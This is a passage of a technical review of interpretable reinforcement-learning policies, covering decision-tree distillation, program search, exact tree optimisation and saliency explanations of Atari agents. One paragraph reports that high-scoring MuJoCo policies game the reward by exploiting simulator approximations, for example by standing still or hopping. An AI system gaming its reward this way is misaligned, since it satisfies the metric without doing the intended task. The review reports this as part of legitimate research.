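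Returns also take a lot of new data to estimate. A modeller can score a thousand classifiers on the same stored records, but has to run each policy through its own episodes. Oller and colleagues ran about 3 million episodes for five of the simplest tasks in the field, which took almost 20 hours on a 32-core machine. A hospital can't test thousands of dosing policies on patients to see how many are good.

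*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) used a complete formal model of a small taxi task, so software could compute each policy's behaviour exactly instead of estimating it. Of 100 networks trained to imitate an optimal policy for completing five jobs, 82 behaved identically, but many of these ranked the importance of the input features differently. When five of the policies had to complete seven jobs instead, their chance of success ranged from 0 to 100%. Policies with the same return can therefore differ greatly once the task changes, so return alone is a poor basis for choosing among them.

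Gross and colleagues knew of no earlier work that extended the Rashomon effect to sequential decisions. They require policies to behave identically, which is much stricter than requiring nearly equal return, and they didn't ask whether any of the 82 networks had a simple equivalent. Nobody appears to have proved a version of the ball argument for policies or measured whether its premises hold in a realistic task.

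### Optimal trees for mazes

For mazes, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved directly that a simple optimal policy exists. Their mazes have $d$ dimensions and $k$ obstacles, and the theorem guarantees an optimal decision tree whose depth is at most proportional to

$$\log k + 2^d.$$

The theorem requires the obstacles to be boxes aligned with the axes. The agent moves one unit at a time along one axis, and every move costs 1. Moves have predictable results, but the theorem also covers noise that gives each action the same fixed chance of leaving the agent where it is. Each branch of the tree may test a weighted sum of the coordinates.

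The proof uses the fact that many routes are equally good. In two dimensions, Mansour and colleagues extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and add a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal, dividing the maze into rectangles. They show that some shortest route always goes from the starting point to a corner of its rectangle and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. A standard algorithm can find the best routes between corners. To choose an action, the tree locates the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the four corners.

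With 100 obstacles, this takes about 19 questions: 8 to find the column, 8 to find the row and 3 to choose the corner. But the lines create up to 40,804 rectangles, and the tree may need separate branches for each of them. Ten times as many obstacles would add only about six questions but multiply the rectangles by almost a hundred. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth alone, so their tree can be easy to follow for one state but far too large to read in full. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour's group calls the tree interpretable without measuring whether it is.

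The $2^d$ term also limits the result, because a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners to compare for a single action. Mansour and colleagues suggest that a maze could represent drug doses, with unsafe combinations as obstacles, but a patient's response to a drug is less predictable than a move in a maze. They leave other kinds of noise and tasks beyond mazes as open problems. They also say that good interpretable policies may exist for Go, chess and Atari that nobody has found yet.

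### Linear policies for simulated robots

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, tested linear policies on six walking and swimming robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Many researchers had used neural networks for these tasks. A linear policy, $a = Ms$, multiplies the state $s$ by a table of weights $M$ to get the forces $a$ on the joints. Their search tries the weights with a random change added and with the same change subtracted, then moves them in the direction that gave the higher return.

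This approach produced good policies for all six robots. For Humanoid, the most complex, the average return exceeded 11,500, the highest that anyone had reported. On four of the tasks, they compared their scores with those of four methods that train networks, after equal amounts of simulated experience:

| Robot | Linear policy | Best network method | Worst network method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
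| HalfCheetah | 5,024 | 11,500 | 1,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | 3,500 | 800 |
| Ant | 2,072 | 2,500 | 0 |

The network scores are approximate, because Mania and colleagues read them off another group's graphs. On HalfCheetah, the linear policy scored less than half as much as the best network. The gap could be due to a limit of linear policies or of the method used to search for them.

The table also shows why comparing algorithms is less informative for policies than for classifiers. All four comparison methods train neural networks, yet their scores on HalfCheetah range from 1,800 to 11,500. The spread reflects differences in how the methods explore and learn, so it is weak evidence of how many good policies exist. Results also vary with the random seed. When Mania and colleagues repeated their search with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots but only 20% on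 Walker2d.

A policy can score well on these tasks without walking well. A Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns nearly 5,000 points for not falling over, and some high-scoring policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Recht (2018) concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that the tasks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning to walk sensibly.

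These results show that a linear policy can work without hidden layers, but a person may still be unable to follow it. HalfCheetah has 17 state variables and 6 actions, so a linear policy for it has 102 weights. Humanoid has 376 state variables and 17 actions, which requires 6,392 weights.

### Programs, Pong and Seaquest

The main evidence Rudin and colleagues cite against simple policies comes from Verma and colleagues (2018), who searched for short, readable programs that imitate a trained network. The programs carried over to new environments but performed slightly worse than the networks. Rudin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, both consistent with this drop in performance. The method approximated a trained network instead of optimising a readable policy from the start, or there may have been no sparse rule-based policy that performed well.

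Kohler and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from the roughly 40,000 distilled policies on which they tested their measures of running time and size. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return. No baseline solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables.

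"Solved" means passing a threshold, which may be far below the best known return. For HalfCheetah, Kohler and colleagues set the threshold at 3,000, about a quarter of what the best network method scored in Mania and colleagues' comparison. A policy can pass it without being as good as the black box, which is the standard in question 10.2. Even with the best imitation method, the students performed worse on average than their experts on both the robot tasks and the Atari games.

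No class of policy offered the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. A tree was best for Pong and a small network for LunarLander. Only imitating policies above a certain level of interpretability solved Pong, and Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation. But the expert they imitated was a large network that also solved the game, so complexity doesn't prevent a policy from playing Pong well, although it may have made imitation harder.

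The failure on Seaquest supports the claim by Glanois and colleagues that readable policies are hard to compute for tasks with many state variables, but the search was small. Kohler and colleagues trained about 400 policies across the four Atari games, compared with 35,000 for the eight classic control tasks. They tried only imitation, with trees of up to 128 nodes and networks of at most two layers of 16 units. Seaquest also has 18 possible actions, three times as many as Pong, so the number of state variables may not be the only obstacle.

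Another possibility is that the list of objects omits something the game requires, so even a complex policy would fail with the same inputs. Researchers could check this by training a large network on the same 180 variables. If the network also failed, the students' simplicity might not be the problem. Success would show that the inputs were sufficient, but it would not rule out a good simple policy.

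### Proving that no simple policy exists

Researchers can prove that a good simple policy exists by finding one, but a failed search does little to prove that none exists. This matters for Rudin's 2019 proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Almost nobody could prove this for policies today.

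A failed search for a simple policy can be misleading. Mania and colleagues' search never found a good linear policy for Humanoid until they rescaled the state variables to vary by similar amounts. Apart from adding a constant to each action, rescaling doesn't change what a linear policy can do, so it mainly improved the search. Two years later, *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) also trained linear policies, by imitating an expert, and didn't get competitive results for Ant or Humanoid in a reasonable time. Without the earlier success, this result would have looked like evidence that those robots need neural networks.

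Random sampling can put an upper limit on how common good policies are. If none of 10,000 randomly drawn policies solves a task, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of policies drawn the same way would solve it. But 0.03% of a large class can be many policies, and a good search has to find only one. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) builds on random guessing to measure how difficult a task is. This measure is close to the quick test that Rudin and colleagues want, but a difficult task can still have a simple solution.

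To show that no good simple policy exists, researchers have to check every policy in the class or prove a lower bound on complexity. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) proves such a bound for an artificial task. The state is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. At each step, the digits shift one place left and the first drops out. The agent earns about 1 point whenever the first digit is 1. It has two actions, one of which also adds $2^{-H}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Ignoring carries, this flips one digit, which reaches the front about $H$ steps later.

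The optimal policy is to flip the digit whenever it would otherwise be 0. This digit alternates as the state increases from 0 to 1, so the policy switches between actions over $2^{H+1}$ intervals. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this is about 2.1 million intervals. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy built from linear pieces needs exponentially many pieces in $H$ to earn even 92% of the best return. So no search, however good, can find a small decision tree that compares the state with thresholds and earns that much.

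The optimal policy still fits on one line: choose the second action if digit $H+1$ is 0. This policy is very simple if tests on binary digits are allowed, but no simple policy performs well if only thresholds are allowed. A proof that no simple policy exists therefore applies only to a particular class of policies, and the task may have a simple solution in another class.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random tasks with simple dynamics and found that 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. In another task, whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, Q-learning failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. They attributed this to the network being unable to represent the optimal Q-function, which had about 40,000 pieces. However, a network of that size can represent a function with 16,385 pieces, which is more than enough to choose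 the right action in every interval, so training failed to find a good policy that the network could represent.

Dong and colleagues looked at realistic tasks, including controlling a simulated humanoid and turning a cube with a robot hand, and found none that seemed to need more than a sufficiently large neural network. They didn't test whether a small tree or a short program would be enough.

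## Methods for finding interpretable policies

After choosing a class of readable policies, such as trees with at most eight leaves, a researcher still has to find a good policy in that class. For supervised models, standard tools handle the equivalent search well when the dataset is modest. The most common, CART, builds a decision tree from labelled records. It tries thresholds on every input, keeps the split that best separates the labels, and repeats the process within each resulting group.

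CART is fast but greedy, meaning it chooses each split without considering later ones. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is high, and all four combinations are equally common. Whichever input CART tests first, half the records on each side are still "yes", so no first split seems to help. Yet a tree with three splits classifies every record correctly. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, note that greedy methods can learn arbitrarily poor trees and that researchers have responded with exact methods. These methods pass the whole problem to a solver, which finds a tree of a given size and proves that no other tree of that size makes fewer training errors.

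Supervised methods for learning decision trees need a fixed set of records labeled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, nobody has labeled the right action in each state, and the states visited depend on the policy. Engineers can still train a neural network policy by following a gradient, which gives the change in return for a slight change in each weight. A decision tree has no useful gradient. Moving a dosing tree's glucose threshold from 10.0 to 10.1 mmol/L, for example, changes nothing unless a patient's reading falls between the two, and then the dose jumps. Supervised trees also lack a useful gradient, but the CART algorithm can count the errors of thousands of thresholds on the same stored records, whereas testing a new threshold in a policy requires new episodes.

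### Imitating a trained network

Distillation gets around these obstacles by training a network first and using it to label the data. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, an engineer runs the network, records its states and actions, and fits a tree to them with CART. The tree then has no data on the states that its own mistakes lead to. DAgger adds those states:

1. Run the expert and record its states and actions.
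2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches, together with the action the expert would have taken in each.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then keep the best tree.

Each round of DAgger is a supervised problem, so CART can solve it without gradients. When Kohler and colleagues distilled their roughly 40,000 policies, behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both the classic control tasks and the simulated robots.

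DAgger counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, pointed out that the expert often comes with a Q-function, which can show how much each mistake would cost. Their method, VIPER, gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$. The other term is the return if the agent takes the worst action once and the expert then takes over. The weight is therefore large where a single mistake can greatly reduce the return, and close to zero where all actions lead to similar returns. VIPER leaves CART unchanged and samples the training records with probability proportional to their weights. If the expert has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives to each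 action.

### A corridor with one junction

An example shows why the weights matter. An agent starts at the right-hand end of a corridor of 100 squares and can move left or down. In 99 of the squares, the agent hits a wall and loses 1 point if it moves down. The leftmost square has a door in its lower wall, and the agent earns 99 points by moving down through it. If the agent moves left from that square instead, it leaves the corridor and the episode ends with no reward. The expert moves left in the other 99 squares and down at the door.

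A tree with a single leaf, "move left", agrees with the expert in 99 of the 100 states but earns no reward. Adding one branch would fix it, but a learning algorithm that favors small trees may leave that branch out. For example, if the algorithm adds a branch only when it corrects at least 2% of the records, it will omit this one, which corrects 1%. DAgger's extra data don't help, because the one-leaf tree visits the same 100 states as the expert.

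With VIPER's weights, the learner adds the missing branch. Each square's weight is the expert's expected return, which is 99 in every square, minus the expected return after the worst action. In an ordinary square, the worst action is bumping into the wall, which lowers the return to 98, so the weight is 1. At the door, the worst action is moving left, which lowers the return to 0, so the weight is 99. The door now has as much weight as the other 99 squares together, so adding the branch corrects about half of the resampled records instead of 1%.

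Bastani and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a corridor has a large reward near one end and a slightly smaller one at the other. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert in only one state but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. Counting disagreements therefore ranks the left policy higher, whereas adding up the return lost at each step ranks the right policy higher. VIPER's weights only approximate the second measure, because they treat every mistake in a state as if it were the worst possible one.

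Bastani and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of the method loses at most about $T\varepsilon$ in reward over an episode of $T$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the weighted error. The earlier bound for DAgger multiplies the error rate by the reward lost through the worst possible mistake in any state, even if the student never makes that mistake. But the new proof requires a convex loss, a condition decision trees don't meet, so the guarantee doesn't cover VIPER itself.

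### Proofs about extracted trees

In tests on Pong, with positions and velocities as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger for the same score:

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with DAgger | Nodes with VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 | 7,967 | 769 |

A tree with 769 nodes is still too large for most people to follow. The tree extracted for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could check, which is quicker with a smaller tree.

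The most complete proof in the VIPER paper concerns a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test episodes. A solver nevertheless found that the tree can lose when the ball starts close to a side wall, because the paddle can swing back and forth and fail to reach it. The researchers located the part of the tree responsible and added a branch with a safer action. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses as long as the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed isn't too low. The original network didn't lose in the case the solver found, but nobody could tell whether it would lose in others.

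The remaining proofs are narrower. For CartPole, the solver proved that an extracted tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. They chose five random states and computed how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. This took less than three seconds per state. The same check on a neural network took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

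Later evidence on the weights is mixed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* found that, on the original Atari Pong, trees of the same size performed about equally well with and without the weights. This may be because the expert's Q-values were poor estimates, which would make the weights misleading, or because the study used oblique trees, in which a branch could test the difference between two inputs.

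Oblique branches made a much clearer difference. Oblique trees with 64 nodes, given lists of objects as inputs, matched or beat the networks they imitated on six of eight Atari games, while trees that tested one input at a time performed far worse. The eight games included Seaquest, which none of the distilled policies solved in Kohler and colleagues' later comparison. The two results may be compatible, because the later study required a fixed score, while the earlier one compared each tree only with the network it imitated. The earlier study also deleted inputs that never change, which cut Seaquest's list from 172 numbers to 54.

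### Pruning

Another way to get a small tree is to extract a large one and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves, removed branches that the policy seldom used, and accepted each cut only if the new tree passed what they call a non-inferiority test, which sets a minimum return. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, the tolerance is 5%, and the overall floor is 80%. After the first cut, the tree must earn at least 190 points. If it earns 191, it must earn at least 181 after the next cut, and no tree may fall below 160. If a batch of cuts fails, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, so that it can still remove useless branches that were batched with an essential one.

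In medicine, a non-inferiority test requires enough data to rule out a loss larger than a margin set in advance. Ringer and Tokic compare average returns and describe no such calculation. Their figures for LunarLander with continuous actions show why it would be useful:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
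| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree performs far better than the 116-leaf tree, and removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree seems to lower its score by 38 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 100 episodes, the 95% margin of error on that 38-point drop is about 36 points. A pruning rule that compares average scores will therefore sometimes accept a harmful cut or reject a harmless one.

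The results for this task are still encouraging, because a tree with 32 leaves scores above 200 points, the usual threshold for solving it. But pruning can't restore performance lost during distillation. On Walker2d, the tree scored 1,815 before any pruning, while the network scored 3,917.

### Program search with a neural guide

Programs can express more than decision trees can, including sums over past readings, but there are far more of them to search. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) narrowed the search with a sketch, a template that a person writes in advance. They tested the method on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using a sketch that allows if-then-else rules for switching between PID controllers. A PID controller, which is standard in control engineering, corrects an error according to its current size, its recent total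 and how fast it is changing. The search has to find the switching conditions and all the numerical parameters.

A trained network guides the search. The algorithm records laps driven by the network, generates programs whose outputs are close to the network's, and starts from the one that earns the most reward. It then searches programs with a similar structure, tunes their parameters, and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on the recorded data. As in DAgger, it also drives a lap with the current program and computes the action the network would have taken at each point. The search ends when the reward stops improving.

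One program found in this way controls acceleration with only two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see which ones it needed:

| Policy | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
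| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then-else rules | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |
| Program found without data from its own laps | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |
| Program found without a sketch | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |

The search needed a neural network to guide it, data from the program's own laps, and a template supplied by a human. The program was moderately slower than the network on the easier track, but took 45% longer per lap on Aalborg.

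The programs also steered more smoothly than the network, and they completed all four tracks that they had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. When faults blocked two important sensors half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21. Verma and colleagues also proved that small changes in engine speed can't produce large jumps in the program's acceleration. Some of this robustness probably comes from the sketch, because engineers already knew that PID controllers behave well and the network was not given that structure.

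### Training a tree on reward

If the missing gradient can be replaced, an engineer can also train the readable policy on reward from the start instead of using imitation.

Silva and colleagues, whose CartPole trees were easier for people to use than a network, made trees trainable by softening their branches. A soft branch gives some weight to both sides instead of sending a state left or right. If the threshold for glucose is 10 and the reading is 10.5, the branch might give the right-hand side a weight of 0.62 and the left-hand side 0.38. The policy then mixes the actions of all the leaves according to their weights. A small change in the threshold causes a small change in behaviour, so policy-gradient methods work. But each branch also mixes several inputs, which makes the tree hard to read, so the engineer has to convert it into an ordinary tree at the end.

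Converting a tree whose branches test weighted sums of features into one whose branches each test a single feature changes the policy. Suppose that glucose and recent carbohydrates both run from 0 to 1, and a branch gives a larger insulin dose when $0.6 \times \text{glucose} + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates}$ exceeds 0.5. A patient with glucose at 0.4 and carbohydrates at 0.9 scores 0.6 and gets the larger dose. If the final tree tests only whether glucose exceeds 0.5, the same patient gets the smaller dose. When Vos and Verwer tried this method on their own set of small tasks, the resulting trees did no better than random play.

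*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) avoids the conversion by keeping an ordinary tree throughout. Its method, SYMPOL, computes the same 0.62 but rounds it to 1, so the state goes right. Rounding has no useful slope, so the algorithm updates the tree using the slope of the smooth curve instead, about 0.24 at that point. The engineer therefore reads the exact tree that the algorithm trained.

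Training a decision tree policy directly with reinforcement learning is unstable, because a change to the top branch can reroute every state and so alter the data collected for the next update. SYMPOL makes updates less erratic by collecting more experience between them as the policy improves. It also keeps a full-size neural network as the critic, which estimates returns and doesn't need to be interpretable because it is used only during training. Marton and colleagues report trees of about 50 nodes on average, with returns comparable to those of neural networks in most of their test environments.

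Researchers have also trained policies other than trees in this way. Akrour and colleagues built a policy from rules of the form "if the state is close to this example, take this action", and blended the actions when several examples were close. To keep the examples meaningful, the algorithm chose them only from states the agent had visited. Ten examples were enough to produce a walking gait on a simulated four-legged robot with 28 inputs.

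### Turning tree-building into a task for an agent

Topin and colleagues (2021) proposed the iterative bounding MDP, in which an agent builds a decision tree by choosing what information to gather. The agent observes only bounds on each feature, initially 0 and 1, for example, rather than the state itself. It can compare a feature with a threshold, which tightens the bounds, or act in the original task, which resets them. If a feature's value is 0.23, for example, comparing it with 0.5 narrows the bounds from 0–1 to 0–0.5. A policy that depends only on the current bounds is a decision tree, with comparisons as branches and ordinary actions as leaves. The designer sets the reward for a comparison, and a lower reward favours smaller trees.

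One method turns a search over trees into a standard but hard reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees only part of the state and may not remember earlier comparisons, and its policy must be deterministic. Such a problem may have no optimal deterministic policy. Topin and colleagues helped the agent by letting the critic see the full state during training.

In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested the method on seven tiny classification tasks. Each had 16 data points and two features, and a tree of depth 2 could classify every point correctly. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, five times on each task. Neither consistently found the best tree, mainly because neural networks approximated the policy and the Q-function too poorly.

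Kohler and colleagues then rewrote these tasks so that the agent observes everything relevant. This allows dynamic programming, an exact method for fully observable MDPs, to find the tree with the best balance between size and accuracy. The rewriting applies when the underlying task is supervised classification, but in tasks with a real sequence of decisions, the agent still faces the partially observable problem.

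### Exact solutions for small tasks

Vos and Verwer brought the exact methods of supervised learning to policies. Instead of counting errors on fixed records, their method, OMDT, treats the policy's visits to each state as unknowns. Let $x_{s,a}$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The solver then has to

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x_{s',a'},$$

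where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. The constraint requires visits to add up: the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another. Further constraints set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless a tree of the permitted size chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The method needs no labels or gradient, and it works out the state distribution along with the tree.

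Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small tasks, with trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves. VIPER's expert was an optimal policy. In these selected results, 0 is the return of random play and 1 is the best return that any policy can earn:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
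| Tiger against antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, imitation can fail even with a perfect expert. The expert often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its small tree's few leaves to copy the expert's moves there. The tree's own policy never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT instead used its leaves for the states its own policy visited.

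VIPER's failure on the XOR task probably comes from CART's greedy splitting rather than from imitation. A small tree can represent the expert perfectly, but the right action depends on two inputs in the same way as the "yes" label in the example of CART's weakness. Replacing CART with an exact supervised learner inside VIPER might close this gap without any reinforcement learning.

Copying an expert exactly can also make a tree needlessly large. On a 3D navigation task, a tool that reproduces the full optimal policy produced a tree with 68 branches, while OMDT found a tree with seven branches and the same return.

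Within two hours, OMDT's solver proved that its tree was the best of its size on seven of the 13 tasks. On a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, it took two seconds to prove that no tree of depth 3 can earn more than 96% of the best return. A search that fails to find a better tree can't prove that none exists. But OMDT needs the complete transition probabilities and rewards, which an engineer rarely has, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially. On tic-tac-toe, the largest task, VIPER did much better in 21 seconds than OMDT did in two hours.

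### Scheduling programs without a neural guide

ProRL, a recent system, searches for programs without a network to imitate. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies it to job shop scheduling, in which each job must pass through a series of machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules for this, such as giving priority to the shortest operation. At each step, the programs choose among five such rules based on five quantities, including the share of machines that are free. ProRL makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version, and keeps the best.

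The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, on three sets of standard problems:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing among the rules | Program | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 9.14% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 7.08% | 2.80% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 1.02% | 3.90% |

Training a program took about 22 minutes, compared with 77 for the network. With only 100 training episodes instead of 10,000, the programs still beat the network on the largest problems, with a gap of 4.19%. Hu and colleagues attribute the network's weakness to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. The network has to estimate the value of each intermediate step, whereas program search needs only the final result.

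ProRL's search succeeds without a neural guide, while Verma and colleagues' search failed on the harder track without one, probably because ProRL's search is smaller and its building blocks are better. Its programs have a depth of at most 4, and even a random choice among the five rules produces a complete schedule, while most random driving programs crash.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, so these figures don't show how well one program would handle new problems. Some neural schedulers can schedule new problems without retraining. The programs are also less readable than the names of their rules suggest. One fits on five lines, but its two conditions contain 12 coefficients, and a reader has to add up all five quantities to see which rule applies.

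### The case for each approach

Direct learning has the right objective because, as Akrour and colleagues argue, it can find the best readable policy even if that policy's strategy differs from the network's. The results on Frozen Lake support this argument, because the small tree did better with a different route from the network's.

The case for distillation is that it separates learning to act well from fitting an interpretable policy. Learning to act well takes exploration and credit assignment, and neural networks are good at both partly because they are easy to train. Fitting a small tree to known answers is a supervised problem with mature tools. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with an older method that trains a tree directly on CartPole. After 200,000 episodes, the older method scored 104 out of 200, while VIPER got a perfect score with a three-node tree. A simple policy therefore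 existed, but the older method failed to find it.

Newer direct methods have weakened this argument, but they still use networks during training. SYMPOL and the algorithm of Akrour and colleagues both have a neural critic. Verma and colleagues combine the approaches differently, using imitation to propose programs and reward to decide when to stop. If a task has a simulator and a good network, distillation takes less work to try first, since one expert can label data for trees of many sizes. If small trees then do much worse than the expert, direct training can test whether the cause is the tree's size or the imitation.

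This choice matters less in supervised learning because the data already include labels. A modeller can fit a small tree to them directly and needs a network only if the network's smoother predictions make the tree easier to learn.

### The scale reached so far

Exact methods have handled tasks with up to a few thousand states. Pong has far more, even when the input is a list of objects. If each of the input's 20 variables took only ten values, there would be $10^{20}$ combinations.

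Distillation has also worked on Atari games with object lists and on some simulated robots, but trees begin to struggle on the robots. On HalfCheetah, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 5,023 with up to 1,024 leaves, compared with 8,898 for the network. The 64-node oblique trees could not control Walker2d or Hopper. Mania and colleagues' linear policies scored well on both, so these tasks don't seem to need a complicated policy. A tree gives one fixed output per leaf, but a smooth walking motion needs forces that vary continuously with the state, which a weighted sum provides without branching.

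## Explaining the actions of a trained agent

When no readable policy performs well enough, the network still chooses the actions, and people have to rely on explanations of what it does. Many explanation methods come from supervised learning, where they explain one prediction at a time. To explain agents properly, researchers have had to add information about goals, rewards and later events.

### Blurring parts of the screen

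To find out which parts of an image matter to a network, a researcher can hide one part at a time and see how much the output changes. Covering a patch with a grey square can mislead the network, because the square adds edges of its own. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred each patch instead. Let $z(I)$ be the scores that the network gives the possible actions for frame $I$, before it turns them into probabilities, and let $I'_{ij}$ be the same frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$. The saliency of that pixel is

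$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert z(I) - z(I'_{ij}) \big\rVert^2.$$

Suppose a Pong network scores "up", "down" and "stay" at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1, the ball's saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2) = 1$. Blurring an empty corner leaves the scores unchanged, so its saliency is 0.

This method would work equally well on an image classifier. For agents, Greydanus and colleagues added a second map, which shows how blurring affects the network's estimate of future reward. They also made videos of both maps over whole episodes.

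The researchers changed their explanation of the Pong agent's behavior after watching videos with saliency maps. The agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From ordinary videos, the researchers had concluded that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. The researchers then concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable. The ball may still matter, since the agent has a memory of earlier frames and the method blurs only the current one.

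In Ms. Pac-Man, which the agents played badly, the saliency maps didn't highlight the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then looked at the rewards and noticed that the agents lost no points when a ghost caught them.

Nobody knew the right answer in these cases, so the researchers also built a test with a known answer. To each frame they added a few "hint" pixels that showed the move an expert agent would make, and they trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. This is good evidence that a saliency map can find a feature the agent relies on, at least when the feature stays in one place on the screen.

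### Moving the bricks

Researchers usually want to know more than which pixels are important. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent focuses on, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims.

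Atrey and colleagues restated claims based on saliency maps so that an experiment could refute them. In Breakout, for example, a partly built tunnel through the bricks is often salient, and observers infer that the agent has learned to recognise the tunnel and aim the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways.

To test this and two other claims, they used ToyBox, a set of Atari games in which a researcher can change any part of the game's state. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and compared saliency before and after each change.

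In Breakout, shifting the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them right made it more salient. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks, or reflecting the whole scene, also changed the saliency pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

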